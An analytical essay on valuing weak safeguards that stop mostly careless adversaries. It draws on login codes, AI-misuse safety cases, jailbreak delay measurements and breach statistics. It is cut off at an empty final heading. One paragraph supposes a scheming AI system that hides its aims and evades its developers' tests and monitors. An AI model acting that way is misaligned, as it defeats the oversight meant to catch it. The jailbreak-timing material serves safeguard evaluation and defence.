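# How much safety comes from safeguards that stop only careless adversaries

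## What a weak safeguard is and what it means to value one

A weak safeguard is a control that a capable person can defeat with some effort. Much of everyday security consists of such controls, including door locks, shop alarms, identity checks and email filters. They stay in use because many people who intend harm make little effort, so a control that fails against an expert can still stop most attempts. The amount of harm it prevents depends as much on who is attempting it as on how the control works.

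A login code sent by text message is a common example of a weak safeguard. When someone signs in from an unfamiliar device, the service texts a short number to the account holder's phone and opens the account only after the person types it. Most account thieves have only a password from a leaked list, so the code stops them. A determined thief can get past it. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) describes groups that offer to break into a single Google account for about $750 and keep trying for more than a month. In the paper's data, the code blocked every automated attempt but only about three-quarters of the targeted ones. Thomas and Moscicki estimate that one user in a million faces such attackers.

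An adversary is anyone who intends harm and tries to get past a safeguard. A careless adversary puts little effort into getting past safeguards or hiding, whether from low skill, laziness or haste. A skilled adversary has the ability and patience to get past a weak safeguard. Many fall in between, and the attacker mix is the shares of careless, middling and skilled adversaries among those who try. The stop rate is the share of attempts by one type of adversary that a safeguard prevents or exposes in time. A safeguard therefore has a separate stop rate for each type, and an overall figure holds only for the attacker mix it was calculated from. For example, a knitting forum and a dissident newspaper could use the same login code system and get very different protection, because they attract different adversaries.

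Weakness is also a matter of degree. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures it by how long safeguards take to beat. The paper considers AI assistants that developers train to refuse dangerous requests and protect with filters and account bans. A developer pays testers to get past these controls and records how many harmful requests each tester fulfils over time. The developer then compares the results with an estimate of how long people seeking to misuse the assistant would be willing to spend. A control that takes a week to beat is weak against someone willing to spend a month, but it would stop someone willing to spend only an evening.

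### Three kinds of carelessness

A "careless" adversary may lack skill, make little effort, or be competent but slip up. Distinguishing these cases is useful because they respond differently when circumstances change.

People who lack skill do not know how to get past a safeguard, or wrongly believe that they have done so. Clymer and colleagues base their analysis on a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. They count an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks, so their novice is persistent, unlike an expert who soon loses interest. Instructions or a ready-made tool can make up for a lack of skill. A safeguard that works mainly because people do not know a bypass (any way past it) therefore loses much of its value once somebody packages one for others to use.

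Some careless adversaries could do better but don't make the effort. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) describe computer intruders this way in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*. Writing the code to exploit a new software flaw takes a lot of work up front, so an intruder who attacks in bulk has reason to keep using what already works until enough targets have repaired the old flaw. Their model predicts that mass attackers will mostly exploit one flaw per software version, prefer easy flaws, and be slow to take up new ones. They tested these predictions on two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec, and the predictions held. Earlier work they cite estimated that attackers used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in vulnerability databases. Because these adversaries are choosing not to make the effort, they can change their minds. When a defender closes the easy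 route, some will give up and others will do the work they had been putting off.

A slip is an avoidable error that exposes or stops an adversary, and even a skilled adversary who is trying hard can make one. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes something close to this among trained workers, who press the wrong button or forget a step in a familiar task because they no longer need to concentrate on it. According to HSE, training cannot eliminate such errors, but better task design makes them rarer, while distraction, time pressure and workload make them more likely. HSE separates them from mistakes, in which someone does the wrong thing believing it to be right, and from violations, which are deliberate shortcuts taken to get a job done efficiently. Mistakes correspond roughly to lack of skill and violations to lack of effort. The parallel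 is limited because HSE is writing about employees, who rarely mean harm and have no reason to hide.

A weak safeguard can sometimes stop skilled adversaries who are making an effort because they still make slips, so its value against them depends heavily on how common slips are. HSE cautions against risk assessments that state precise probabilities of human failure without documenting the assumptions or data behind them. The caution applies even more to adversaries, because those who make no slips may never appear in any record. HSE also notes that a single failure can be hard to place in one category. Someone reading about an offender after an arrest often cannot tell whether the offender did not know better, did not care, or forgot.

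### Preventing an act and exposing it

Some safeguards, such as locks, login codes and an AI model's refusals, prevent an act. Others, such as audit logs and reports to the police, expose it once it has begun. Many systems do both. The filters that Clymer and colleagues describe block harmful requests and log them, and a user who keeps making such requests loses the account and, in egregious cases, may be reported to the authorities.

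In *Computer Security in the Real World*, an essay from the early 2000s, the computer scientist Butler Lampson attributes ordinary security mostly to the risk of being caught and punished. In his view, locks serve "to prevent casual intrusion", and crime stays in check because the police catch enough of the people who do break in. A would-be offender weighs the gain against the severity of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A control that physically stops no one can therefore still reduce the number who try.

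Exposing an attack also limits how often it can be repeated. The essay *weakest link fallacy* gives the example of card readers that receive regular lists of card numbers involved in fraud. A thief can abuse a card only until the next update reaches the readers, which usually contains the damage.

None of this is much use where a single act does all the harm, or where nobody can reach the offender. Lampson points out that restoring a system from backups does nothing for a secret that has already leaked, and that defenders in national security have no police or courts to punish attackers. An intruder whom the system has failed to stop might also alter or destroy the record of the attack. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* recounts that this made Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who drew up a well-known list of such principles in 1975, sceptical about recording attacks. Most analysts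 have since accepted the practice.

An adversary needs to beat a preventive control only once, and can often try again, but escaping exposure means avoiding mistakes from the first preparations until long after the act. One mistake can be enough to expose them, so a skilled adversary's slips should matter more where somebody keeps and reads records. However, an arrest a year after an attempt may spare future victims, but it does not count towards the stop rate for that attempt.

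### The strongest attacker and the harm removed

Security engineers usually rate a system by the strongest attacker it can resist. *Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, describes how this works under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. Evaluators score an attack by adding up points for what it demands of the attacker. A product earns no rating if an attack scoring nine points or fewer succeeds against it, and it counts as resistant to an attacker of "high" potential only if every successful attack scores above 24. EU law defines its assurance levels similarly. The "substantial" level concerns attackers with limited skills and resources, and the "high" level those with significant skills and resources.

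There are good grounds for this rule. Adversaries choose how to attack, so one who persists against a single target will tend to find whatever gap exists. Computers increase the possible damage because, as Lampson observes, an attacker who can wreck one system may be able to wreck millions at once. ETSI also warns developers that attackers refine and share their methods, and that a product able to resist high-potential attackers on release may later resist only basic ones. The rule is also convenient, because testers can establish in a laboratory whether an attack works but cannot observe the mix of attackers there. Lampson (2009), in *Usable Security*, remarks that the factors in security decisions are usually unknown and that people seldom try to estimate them.

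A worst-case rating shows whether a sufficiently able person can get past a control, but not how much the control reduces harm. Suppose two controls both fail against skilled adversaries, but one stops half of all careless attempts and the other stops 95%. They get the same worst-case rating, yet the second is far better for anyone harmed mainly by careless adversaries.

In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the security researcher Cormac Herley works out what follows from using the worst-case rule to answer both questions. If safety requires blocking every possible attack, then blocking all but one achieves nothing, and the marginal benefit of almost any measure is zero. Nobody could choose between measures, because all of them would be necessary. Herley also objects that with two billion people online and as many as two million attackers, users would still outnumber attackers a thousand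 to one, so most users cannot have a persistent personal enemy. In practice, most people ignore most security advice and escape regular harm, which is hard to explain if attackers exploit every gap.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) attributes the gap between possible and actual harm to the economics of attacking many people at once. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account. But learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth, so the attack loses money at scale even if it looks simple against one person.

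Herley limits this argument to attackers who want money and whose gains must on average exceed their costs. A government or a person with a grudge need not break even. Averaging over attempts can also mislead because attempts differ in how much damage they do. If the rare skilled adversary causes most of the harm, a control can stop nearly every attempt and still prevent little of the harm. An average-case estimate therefore has to weight attempts by their consequences, and where one success would be catastrophic, it may end up close to the engineers' worst-case judgement.

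### Three decisions

People need an estimate of what a weak safeguard is worth when they decide whether to install it, whether to keep it, and whether to rely on it instead of something stronger. Evidence that justifies one of these decisions may not be enough to justify another.

Deciding whether to install a control means comparing it with having nothing in its place. Lampson describes practical security as a balance between the cost of protection and the risk of loss, which is the cost of recovering from a loss times its probability. With login codes, much of the burden falls on honest users. Thomas and Moscicki report an experiment in which 38% of users did not have their phone available when Google asked for proof of identity. They give the risk of locking people out as a reason for not demanding such proof at every sign-in. A rough estimate is enough for this decision if the harm the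 control prevents plainly exceeds the nuisance it causes.

Whether to keep a control has to be decided again whenever the mix of attackers changes or a bypass becomes easier to obtain. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the July 2025 digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still permits codes sent over the telephone network but places them alone in a "restricted" category. An organisation that uses them must accept the risk, acknowledge that it will probably grow, offer users an unrestricted alternative and prepare a plan for moving away from the codes. Anyone reviewing an old control should be wary of judging it by recorded incidents, which are mostly the attempts that got past it. The attempts it stopped may have left no trace, so a control that prevents many attacks can look useless.

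Relying on a weak safeguard means going without a stronger one, or doing something dangerous because the weak one is there. Whether to rely on it depends on the harm it fails to stop. Thomas and Moscicki recommend Google's strictest protection programme to journalists, activists and political campaign teams, and found that no user who signed in exclusively with physical security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during their investigation. A texted code can be well worth using for the general public and still be a poor choice as a campaign manager's main defence.

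AI developers face the same decision when they release a model that could help someone do serious damage. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer set a limit on expected harm and withhold the model if the estimated risk exceeds it. The developer keeps testing after release, so that it can repair the safeguards or restrict access before the risk reaches the limit. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute also argues for tying measurements to thresholds in this way, and adds that developers will have to revisit their estimates as people discover new jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's refusals.

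In all of these cases the adversary is a person, but it could also be a scheming AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. If it tried, a capable system might defeat the tests and monitors its developers use to oversee it, so some of these may be weak safeguards. Their value would then depend on how often a scheming system lacks the skill to evade them, does not try, or makes a mistake.

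## Setting up the estimate

Estimating how much harm a weak safeguard prevents takes four quantities for each type of adversary:

- N, the number of attempts they make in a given period
- h, the average harm an attempt would do without the safeguard
- s, the stop rate
- d, the share of the prevented harm that returns through displacement, which happens when blocked adversaries move to another target, tool or method.

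Multiplying these for each type and adding up the results gives the total:

harm prevented = sum over types of N × h × s × (1 − d)

Dividing that total by the sum of N × h, the harm expected without the safeguard, gives the harm-weighted value, which is the share of expected harm that the safeguard removes. The average h already allows for attempts that fail on their own. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each success does 100 units of damage, h is 10.

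### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people each try once to misuse a service, and nobody the control stops goes elsewhere.

| Type | Attempts | Harm per attempt | Stop rate | Attempts stopped | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 900 | 1 | 90% | 810 | 810 |
| Middling | 90 | 10 | 40% | 36 | 360 |
| Skilled | 10 | 10 or 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 846 | 1,170 |

The control stops 85% of attempts. If a skilled attacker does 10 units of harm, total harm without the control would be 1,900 units, and the control removes 62% of it. If a skilled attacker does 1,000 units, total harm without the control would be 11,800 units, and the control removes only 10%.

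The control prevents 1,170 units of harm in both cases. People can weigh that figure against the cost of installing the control without knowing how dangerous the skilled attackers are, but they need to know this before relying on it, because the remaining harm is 730 units in the milder case and 10,630 in the more serious one. If each skilled attacker causes 1,000 units of harm, stopping one would prevent more harm than stopping all 900 careless attackers.

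Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, make a similar calculation for cybercrime. They divide about $500 billion of annual damage among five tiers of attacker, from low-skill criminals to states. In their figures, the lowest tier makes 97% of the attempts but does 24% of the harm, so a control that stopped every attack from that tier and no others would remove less than a quarter of the damage. Harm per successful attack ranges from $10,000 for a stolen account to $10 billion for a national-scale compromise. Anterola and colleagues chose these numbers themselves and adjusted them to add up to $500 billion, so the figures illustrate how far counting attempts can mislead but don't measure who causes cybercrime losses.

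The same paper uses stop rates that differ by attacker tier. Anterola and colleagues assume that if a developer offered a powerful AI model only to vetted customers, about 1% of the lowest-tier attackers would pass the identity checks, but nearly all state attackers would. They assume that ordinary safety filters remove 40% of the harm from the lowest tier and 55% from the highest, which is surprising because skilled people can get around filters. They present all of these values as targets for auditors to check. They also use the formula in reverse. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year, so safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of it to bring the addition below $1 billion.

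The counts and harms may be harder to estimate than the stop rates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine security experts how AI would change each part of a ransomware attack on a small business. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success. This may be partly because counts, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

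Estimated probabilities can also be very inaccurate. Anterola and colleagues estimated the chance of completing one kind of network intrusion at 60% from test results, but at 8.4% by multiplying the chances of each stage. With inputs this uncertain, it is safer to repeat the calculation over a range of values, as with the two figures for skilled attackers above, than to report a single result.

### Allowing for displacement

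In the worked example, suppose that a tenth of the harm prevented among careless adversaries and half of the harm prevented among middling ones returns by another route. The harm prevented then falls from 1,170 units to 909. If skilled attackers do 10 units of harm each, the harm-weighted value drops from 62% to 48%.

Displacement can happen within a single attack. Anterola and colleagues allow for intruders who can enter a network either by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw. If each method works 40% of the time, independently, and an intruder tries both, 64% of intruders get in. A control that ended phishing would look perfect if we measured only phishing, but 40% of intruders would still get in through software flaws, so it would prevent three in eight break-ins.

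Displacement also takes time, so its size depends on the period the estimate covers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models adversaries looking for a substitute after a developer withholds an AI model. The wait is random, and each adversary's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time until they succeed. At the rate the paper uses to illustrate sophisticated adversaries, the average wait is about a year, and 61% find a substitute within one year. Opportunists usually have fewer alternatives and may never find one. If this is right, displacement is smallest among careless adversaries, who make up most of those a weak safeguard stops.

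Some substitutes are easy to find, however. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much AI models helped with fraud. "Uncensored" versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, helped noticeably more than models with safeguards, although the help was limited overall. A fraudster refused by a commercial assistant could switch to one of these models, and the assistant's developer would no longer see what they were doing.

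The formula also leaves out the burden on honest users, which Commey includes. He considers safeguards that a skilled user can remove from an open-weight model, so their stop rate against skilled adversaries is zero. They are still worth including if the opportunistic misuse they deter outweighs the legitimate work they obstruct and any other benefits lost. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the model with removable safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. He warns that these shares depend strongly on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

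### When a safeguard costs time

The basic formula needs a stop rate for each type of adversary. Clymer and colleagues offer a way to obtain one, by turning their comparison of evasion time with patience into a model. It has four main terms:

- a is the expected number of attempts in a year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- f(t) describes how willingness to spend time varies among the people attempting misuse.
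- p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t on an attempt succeeds.

The risk in a year is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over people with different amounts of patience. The success curve p(t) differs across three situations: no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and an assistant with them. Experts on the threat estimate the curve for no assistant, and tests of what the model can do inform the curve for an assistant without safeguards. The uplift is the extra risk the safeguarded assistant creates, calculated as the risk with that assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

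The printed equation for the case without AI seems to have the wrong subscript. It uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant, although Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for no assistant. If we followed the equation literally, we would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unprotected one, and the uplift could never be greater than zero because safeguards in this model only delay success.

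The curve for the safeguarded assistant comes from the testers' results. Suppose someone needs answers to 40 harmful requests and can use ten a week. Without safeguards this takes four weeks. If getting past the safeguards for all 40 takes another four weeks, the person has the same chance of success after eight weeks as they would otherwise have had after four. In the paper's notation, r requests at a rate of Q a week take r/Q weeks, the time spent evading safeguards is E(r), and

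p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where "pre" and "post" mean before and after the developer adds safeguards. The safeguards move the success curve to the right, and people whose patience runs out during the added time never reach the point they would have reached without it.

Clymer and colleagues convert account bans into time as well. During the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

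The effect is easy to calculate if patience follows an exponential distribution. This means that people who are still trying have the same chance of giving up in the next week however long they have already spent. With average patience of four weeks, that chance is about 22% a week. If a safeguard adds a delay of c weeks at the start, the share of people who outlast it is e^(−c/4). Those who do have as much patience left, on average, as the whole group had at the beginning. Success therefore falls by

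1 − e^(−c/4)

whatever the shape of the original success curve. Four added weeks cut it by 63%, and two added days by about 7%.

Replacing the 4 with a group's average patience gives that group's stop rate. Published tests provide delays for the formula. AISI reports a 40-fold increase in the time its experts needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse, between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes an increase from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. The table applies the 10-minute and seven-hour delays to three hypothetical groups.

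| Average patience | Stopped by a 10-minute delay | Stopped by a seven-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 5% | 90% |
| 30 hours | 0.6% | 21% |
| 300 hours | 0.06% | 2% |

These delays should be used with care because they measure how long experts took to find a new jailbreak. A novice might need much longer to find one, or only minutes to copy someone else's. The delays also vary by subject, so a delay measured for one kind of harm should not be used for another. Davies gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were also about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

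### Testing the assumptions

The example above simplifies by assuming an exponential distribution of patience, and a few very patient people can change the result. Suppose 90% of people have an average patience of two weeks and the other 10% an average of 22 weeks, with patience exponentially distributed within each group. The overall average is still four weeks. If the project takes eight weeks without safeguards, safeguards that add four weeks cut success by 30%, compared with 63% before. About four-fifths of the people who would have lasted the original eight weeks belong to the patient group, and most of that group can last another four.

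Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can choose cautious values so that the errors lead to an overestimate of the risk.

**The model assumes that success takes at least two weeks.** This suits harms that require a long project. But people who would stop after an evening add no risk in the model, with or without safeguards, so stopping them doesn't lower the estimate. Under the same rule, a login page or shop alarm, which mostly stops people who try briefly, would look almost worthless. The assumption also fails where a few answers are enough to do serious damage. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of argument is hard to make for such threats, and leave the fastest-moving ones for future work.

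The estimate assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, but an AI assistant might encourage people to try who otherwise wouldn't. Suppose 100 people a year attempt something with a 1% chance of success, and a safeguarded assistant raises the chance to 1.2%. With attempts fixed, the uplift is 0.2 successes a year. If the assistant also raises the number of attempts to 150, the uplift is 0.8, four times as much. In the nine attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, AI affected the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per attack, and no single factor dominated in every scenario. Most of their estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, so they are weak evidence on the size of each effect. A safeguard might also discourage some people from trying, in which case assuming a fixed number of attempts would overstate the uplift.

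**The estimate assumes that the assistant affects risk only through time.** The scenarios in which AI raises the damage from each attack also count against this assumption. Some of the safeguard's obstacles are also hard to measure in hours. A banned user loses the time needed to open another account, but a report to the police might make the same person stop at once, however much patience they have left.

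**The estimate assumes that people make the same requests in the same order.** In practice, someone who meets a refusal can use a different model or do without AI, which limits how much harm a safeguard on one assistant can prevent. Suppose the chance of success is 10% with an unprotected assistant and 6% with no assistant. A 63% cut would reduce the 10% to 3.7%, but anyone who ignored the assistant would still have a 6% chance, so the safeguard could normally achieve at most a 40% cut. It could do better only if people wasted so much time on the assistant that they had too little left for other methods.

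The estimate assumes that attempts are independent. That assumption fails when someone publishes a jailbreak, which shortens everyone's delay at once. Clymer and colleagues simulate this kind of sudden bypass separately.

The example assumes that users gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests a day. The developer repairs known jailbreaks every 24 hours, so under this assumption a user who finds one gets only a few useful answers before it stops working. Someone using automated tools could benefit from far more answers in a day. Anterola and colleagues raise a related concern that the number of attempted cyberattacks may come to depend more on what AI can do than on how many attackers there are.

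The tests also probably underestimate how long a safeguard would delay a novice, because developers hire testers who are better at beating safeguards than a typical novice and let them attempt the easiest requests first. This cautious approach is sensible when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but it undervalues the safeguard when deciding whether to keep it. Clymer and colleagues call their estimate a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but believe it is still generally more helpful than having no model.

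### Repeated exposure

Many adversaries make more than one attempt, and each attempt may expose them. If the chance of detection is q each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of detecting someone at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance of at least one detection is 23% over five attempts, 51% over 14 and 92% over 50. These figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent, and they may not be, since a method that escapes detection once may keep escaping for the same reason.

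Suppose a safeguard has an independent 5% chance of detecting each attempt, and an adversary plans 50 equally harmful attempts. The chance of detecting the adversary at least once is 92%. If detection stops the current attempt and all later ones, the adversary still completes about 17.5 attempts on average, so the safeguard prevents 65% of the expected harm. It would prevent only 5% if detected adversaries could simply start again, or if a single attempt were enough to do all the damage.

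A control that blocks 90% of tries gives someone with ten independent tries and no penalty for failing a 65% chance of getting through at least once. A stop rate measured on single tries therefore overstates protection unless something limits how often people can try again. Even a small chance of a permanent ban reduces this risk. If each try has a 10% chance of success and a 5% chance of a permanent ban, someone who keeps trying until they succeed or are banned has a two-in-three chance of success. Without the ban, they would eventually succeed every time.

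## Estimating the attacker mix from breach reports

The harm formula requires the number of attempts by each type of adversary, and nobody counts these directly. Analysts often turn instead to breach reports, which describe attacks that succeeded. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. It gives figures on how intruders got in, who they were and what they wanted, but not on how capable they were or how hard they tried, so analysts have to infer the attacker mix.

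### What the figures count

Almost a hundred organisations, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, supply cases to Verizon. Verizon adds publicly disclosed incidents, its own investigations and data it collects in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns. It then sorts every case into a common set of categories. A case counts as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party.

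Breaches are counted by victim organisation, so one gang can account for many of them. In 2025 a ransomware gang, which extorts money by encrypting or stealing data, used a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's business software to compromise more than 100 organisations. That gang counts more than 100 times as much as one that broke into a single company. This weighting suits the harm formula, which uses attempts, but the result doesn't show how many criminals of each type there are.

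Percentages leave out cases where the relevant fact is unknown, and they can add up to more than 100% because one breach may involve several methods. Four of the figures are easy to misread:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 31% | Breaches whose first known step was exploiting a software flaw |
| 13% | Breaches whose first known step was abusing credentials, such as a stolen password |
| 39% | Breaches in which intruders abused credentials at any point |
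| 26% | Known exploited flaws that an organisation had fixed on every affected machine |

The three breach figures exclude breaches caused by employees making errors or misusing their own access. Three times as many breaches involve credential abuse as begin with it, so a login code might interrupt far more breaches than the 13% suggests.

The 13% is also hard to compare with the previous year's 22%, because Verizon has started to count pretexting, in which an attacker uses an invented story to talk someone into helping, as a separate first step. Without that change the figure would have been 16%, so about three points of the nine-point drop come from the new category rather than from a change in attackers' behaviour.

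The 26% is the share of flaws that organisations had fixed on every affected machine, out of those that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been used by attackers. They had fixed another 58% on some machines and 16% on none. The results look much better in a separate dataset that tracks each affected machine, where 65% of instances were closed within 28 days. This second measure shows how much repair work defenders have done, but the first is also useful because an intruder may need only one machine that they missed.

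### Effort spent and effort available

Attackers evidently use old and easy methods heavily. Verizon examined 991 flaws from the CISA catalogue that showed some attack activity over a year. Attackers were exploiting nearly half of them almost every day, and four-fifths of that group had been public since before 2024.

A breach shows how much effort the attacker used, but the attacker may have been capable of more. Even skilled attackers take the easy way in when it is open, since a harder method takes more effort and may reveal a technique worth saving. Breach reports alone therefore can't establish that most attackers are careless.

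A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose careless attackers use only easy methods, while skilled attackers always get in and use a hard method only where no easy one is open. Let o be the share of skilled attackers' targets with an easy way in, and H the share of all breaches that involved a hard method. Skilled attackers then use hard methods in a fraction 1 − o of their breaches, so

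skilled share of breaches = H / (1 − o)

Suppose skilled attackers use a hard method only when a target has no easy way in, and 10% of breaches involved a hard method. If half of their targets had an easy way in, skilled attackers committed 20% of the breaches. Their share rises to 50% if 80% of the targets had an easy way in, and to 100% if 90% did. The same 10% is therefore compatible with very different populations of attackers, and it becomes less informative as defences get worse.

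Defences seem to be poor enough for this to be a problem. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 flaws from the CISA catalogue to repair. At a 26% rate of complete repair, about 12 of them would remain open on at least one machine, although an outsider might not be able to reach that machine. Defences inside networks can also be weak. In 16% of organisations with suitable data, an intruder who had taken over an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of reaching an important administrative account or system.

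H is also hard to measure. Verizon reports that attackers used 29% of catalogued flaws before the flaws were publicly disclosed, which suggests that someone had found them independently. However, this figure counts flaws rather than breaches, and thousands of less able intruders can later use a flaw that one group discovered.

Attackers can also buy what they lack the skill to do. Initial access brokers are criminals who break into networks and sell the access, typically at about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. A buyer who then rents ransomware can carry out a breach that looks sophisticated without being able to do most of it alone. The model above would wrongly count that buyer as skilled.

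### Why many poorly protected people escape attack

The argument in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that mass attacks must pay on average helps to explain why attackers leave so many easy ways in alone. Florêncio and Herley cite estimates that fewer than 5% of internet users have an account hijacked each year, although about 20% choose a pet's name or a significant date as a password. In their model, an attacker who does not know in advance who is vulnerable has an expected profit of

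(1 − b) × sum over targets of (p × G) − C

Here b is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, p is the chance that a given target falls for the attack, G is the gain from that target, and C is the cost of reaching everyone.

Suppose it costs $1 to research each person's pets, and one person in 1,000 has an account that this research would open, worth $500 to the thief. The average return is 50 cents, so the thief loses 50 cents per person, or 75 cents if banks reverse half of the thefts. The vulnerable person's account would repay the $1 spent on them many times over, but the thief also has to pay to research the other 999. Careful users therefore protect careless ones by making the whole attack less profitable.

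Profitable victims are hard to identify. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* considers an attacker who needs one attack in 20 to be profitable when only one target in 10,000 is. The attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. For comparison, by Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among those without it.

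*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who put effort into each victim need a few people whose wealth is both exceptional and visible. *Small World* shows that attackers who look for the same signs go after the same victims, and together extract less than one attacker would alone.

This explanation can hold even if attackers are competent. An able criminal who wants money will leave weakly protected people alone if finding and robbing them takes too much effort for the reward. That most users escape harm is therefore poor evidence that a large share of attackers are careless. It shows that attackers' effort depends on the reward, which can change.

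CircleID's *Importance of Understanding Attacker Target Selection* (2021) cites the Sobig.f virus of 2003, when virus writing and spam converged. People already knew that hacked computers could be used to make money, but few defenders noticed in time that attackers had begun to do it.

Ransomware may be a larger change of the same kind. Herley treated it as one possible way to profit from a compromised computer and considered bank passwords the most valuable thing to steal from consumers. In Verizon's latest data, ransomware appears in 48% of breaches, and the median ransom paid was $139,875. If 9% of victims paid that much, the average return would be about $12,600 per victim, compared with about $700 for access to an ordinary account. This calculation leaves out failed intrusions and all other costs, but it suggests why criminals no longer need to choose their victims very carefully. The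 9% is Verizon's median across gangs for the share of publicly named victims who paid, and the gangs may have invented some of those victims.

The evidence for the economic argument is mostly indirect. Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers keep using old flaws, and Verizon describes many ransomware attacks as opportunistic. Both findings fit the argument. About 96% of ransomware victims of known size were small or medium-sized organisations, but small organisations greatly outnumber large ones, so random targeting could produce a similar share.

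Verizon's figures do not directly test Florêncio and Herley's argument. Florêncio and Herley's model covers consumers, but Verizon excludes attacks on individuals that cannot be tied to harm to an organisation. The argument also covers only attackers seeking money, so an estimate of the skilled share has to add patient intruders who pursue a chosen target for other reasons.

### Using actors, motives and steps

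Outsiders caused 88% of the breaches in Verizon's data and insiders caused 12%. Most of the insider cases were mistakes. Even insiders who deliberately misused their access most often did so for convenience, for example by emailing work files home. Insiders are best left out of this estimate, though this also excludes a small number who stole data on purpose.

State-affiliated groups were responsible for close to 15% of breaches in which investigators could identify the type of outsider, and organised criminals for most of the rest. Investigators could identify the type in 16,491 of the roughly 19,700 breaches that involved outsiders. The state-affiliated share of all breaches involving outsiders would be 13% if none of the unidentified outsiders worked with a state, and 29% if all of them did.

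State affiliation is only a rough sign of skill. North Korea has placed IT workers in foreign companies under stolen identities, apparently mostly to collect their salaries. This takes patience and deception but not necessarily the ability to defeat technical controls. Meanwhile, a criminal gang exploited the previously unknown Oracle flaw.

Motive is not a reliable way to separate the groups either. According to ASIS International's summary of the previous year's edition, state-sponsored actors had an espionage motive in 74% of incidents and a financial one in 28%. Espionage accounted for 17% of all breaches in that edition and 13% in the latest. The drop could reflect a change in who supplied data as well as in who attacked.

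The differences between targets are much larger. Among breaches where investigators knew the motive, espionage was a motive in 2% of those in healthcare and 71% of those at utilities. It was a motive in 3% of breaches in North America and 36% in Asia and the Pacific. Verizon attributes part of the regional difference to who contributes its data, but a hospital and a power company would still be unwise to assume the same attacker mix.

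The number of steps in an attack does not appear to be a better guide to skill. Verizon does not publish a count of steps, but it separates complex "system intrusion" from "basic web application attacks", which usually involve little more than a stolen password or an unrepaired flaw. If complexity reflected ability, espionage should be more common among system intrusions, but it was a motive in 12% of them and 23% of basic web application attacks.

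We would expect this if capable attackers often take the easy way in. Ransomware also appears in 77% of breaches in the complex group, and criminals can carry it out with bought access and rented tools. System intrusion is about six times as common as the basic pattern, so it probably still contains more espionage cases in total. Even so, the number of steps in a breach is weak evidence of how careful or skilled the attacker was.

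### Breaches missing from the record

A breach enters Verizon's data only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, the case has enough detail, and a contributor obtains the case. Verizon acknowledges that many breaches go unreported and that many more remain unknown to their victims. It also says classified breaches are less likely to reach it than publicly disclosed ones.

Skilled intruders are probably more likely to go unnoticed than less skilled ones. Verizon describes one group linked to China that kept access to a network for four years. By contrast, many ransomware gangs announce their victims to pressure them, which makes their breaches unusually easy to count.

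The size of this effect is easy to calculate if we know how much better the record covers ordinary breaches. Let s be the skilled share of recorded breaches, and k the number of times likelier an ordinary breach is to enter the record than a skilled one. The true skilled share of breaches is then

(s × k) / (s × k + 1 − s)

If s is 15% and k is 3, the true share is 35%. If k is 10, it is 64%. But k could also be below 1, because small businesses may never report a minor theft, and ransomware victims who pay quickly sometimes never appear on the gangs' lists. If k is one-half, the true share is only 8%. Verizon gives no estimate of k, and its margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches covers only random sampling error.

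Breach reports omit failed attempts. This undercounts careless adversaries in particular, because existing defences presumably stop more of their attempts. Studies of cybercrime forums, however, can include some people who never succeed.

### A worked range

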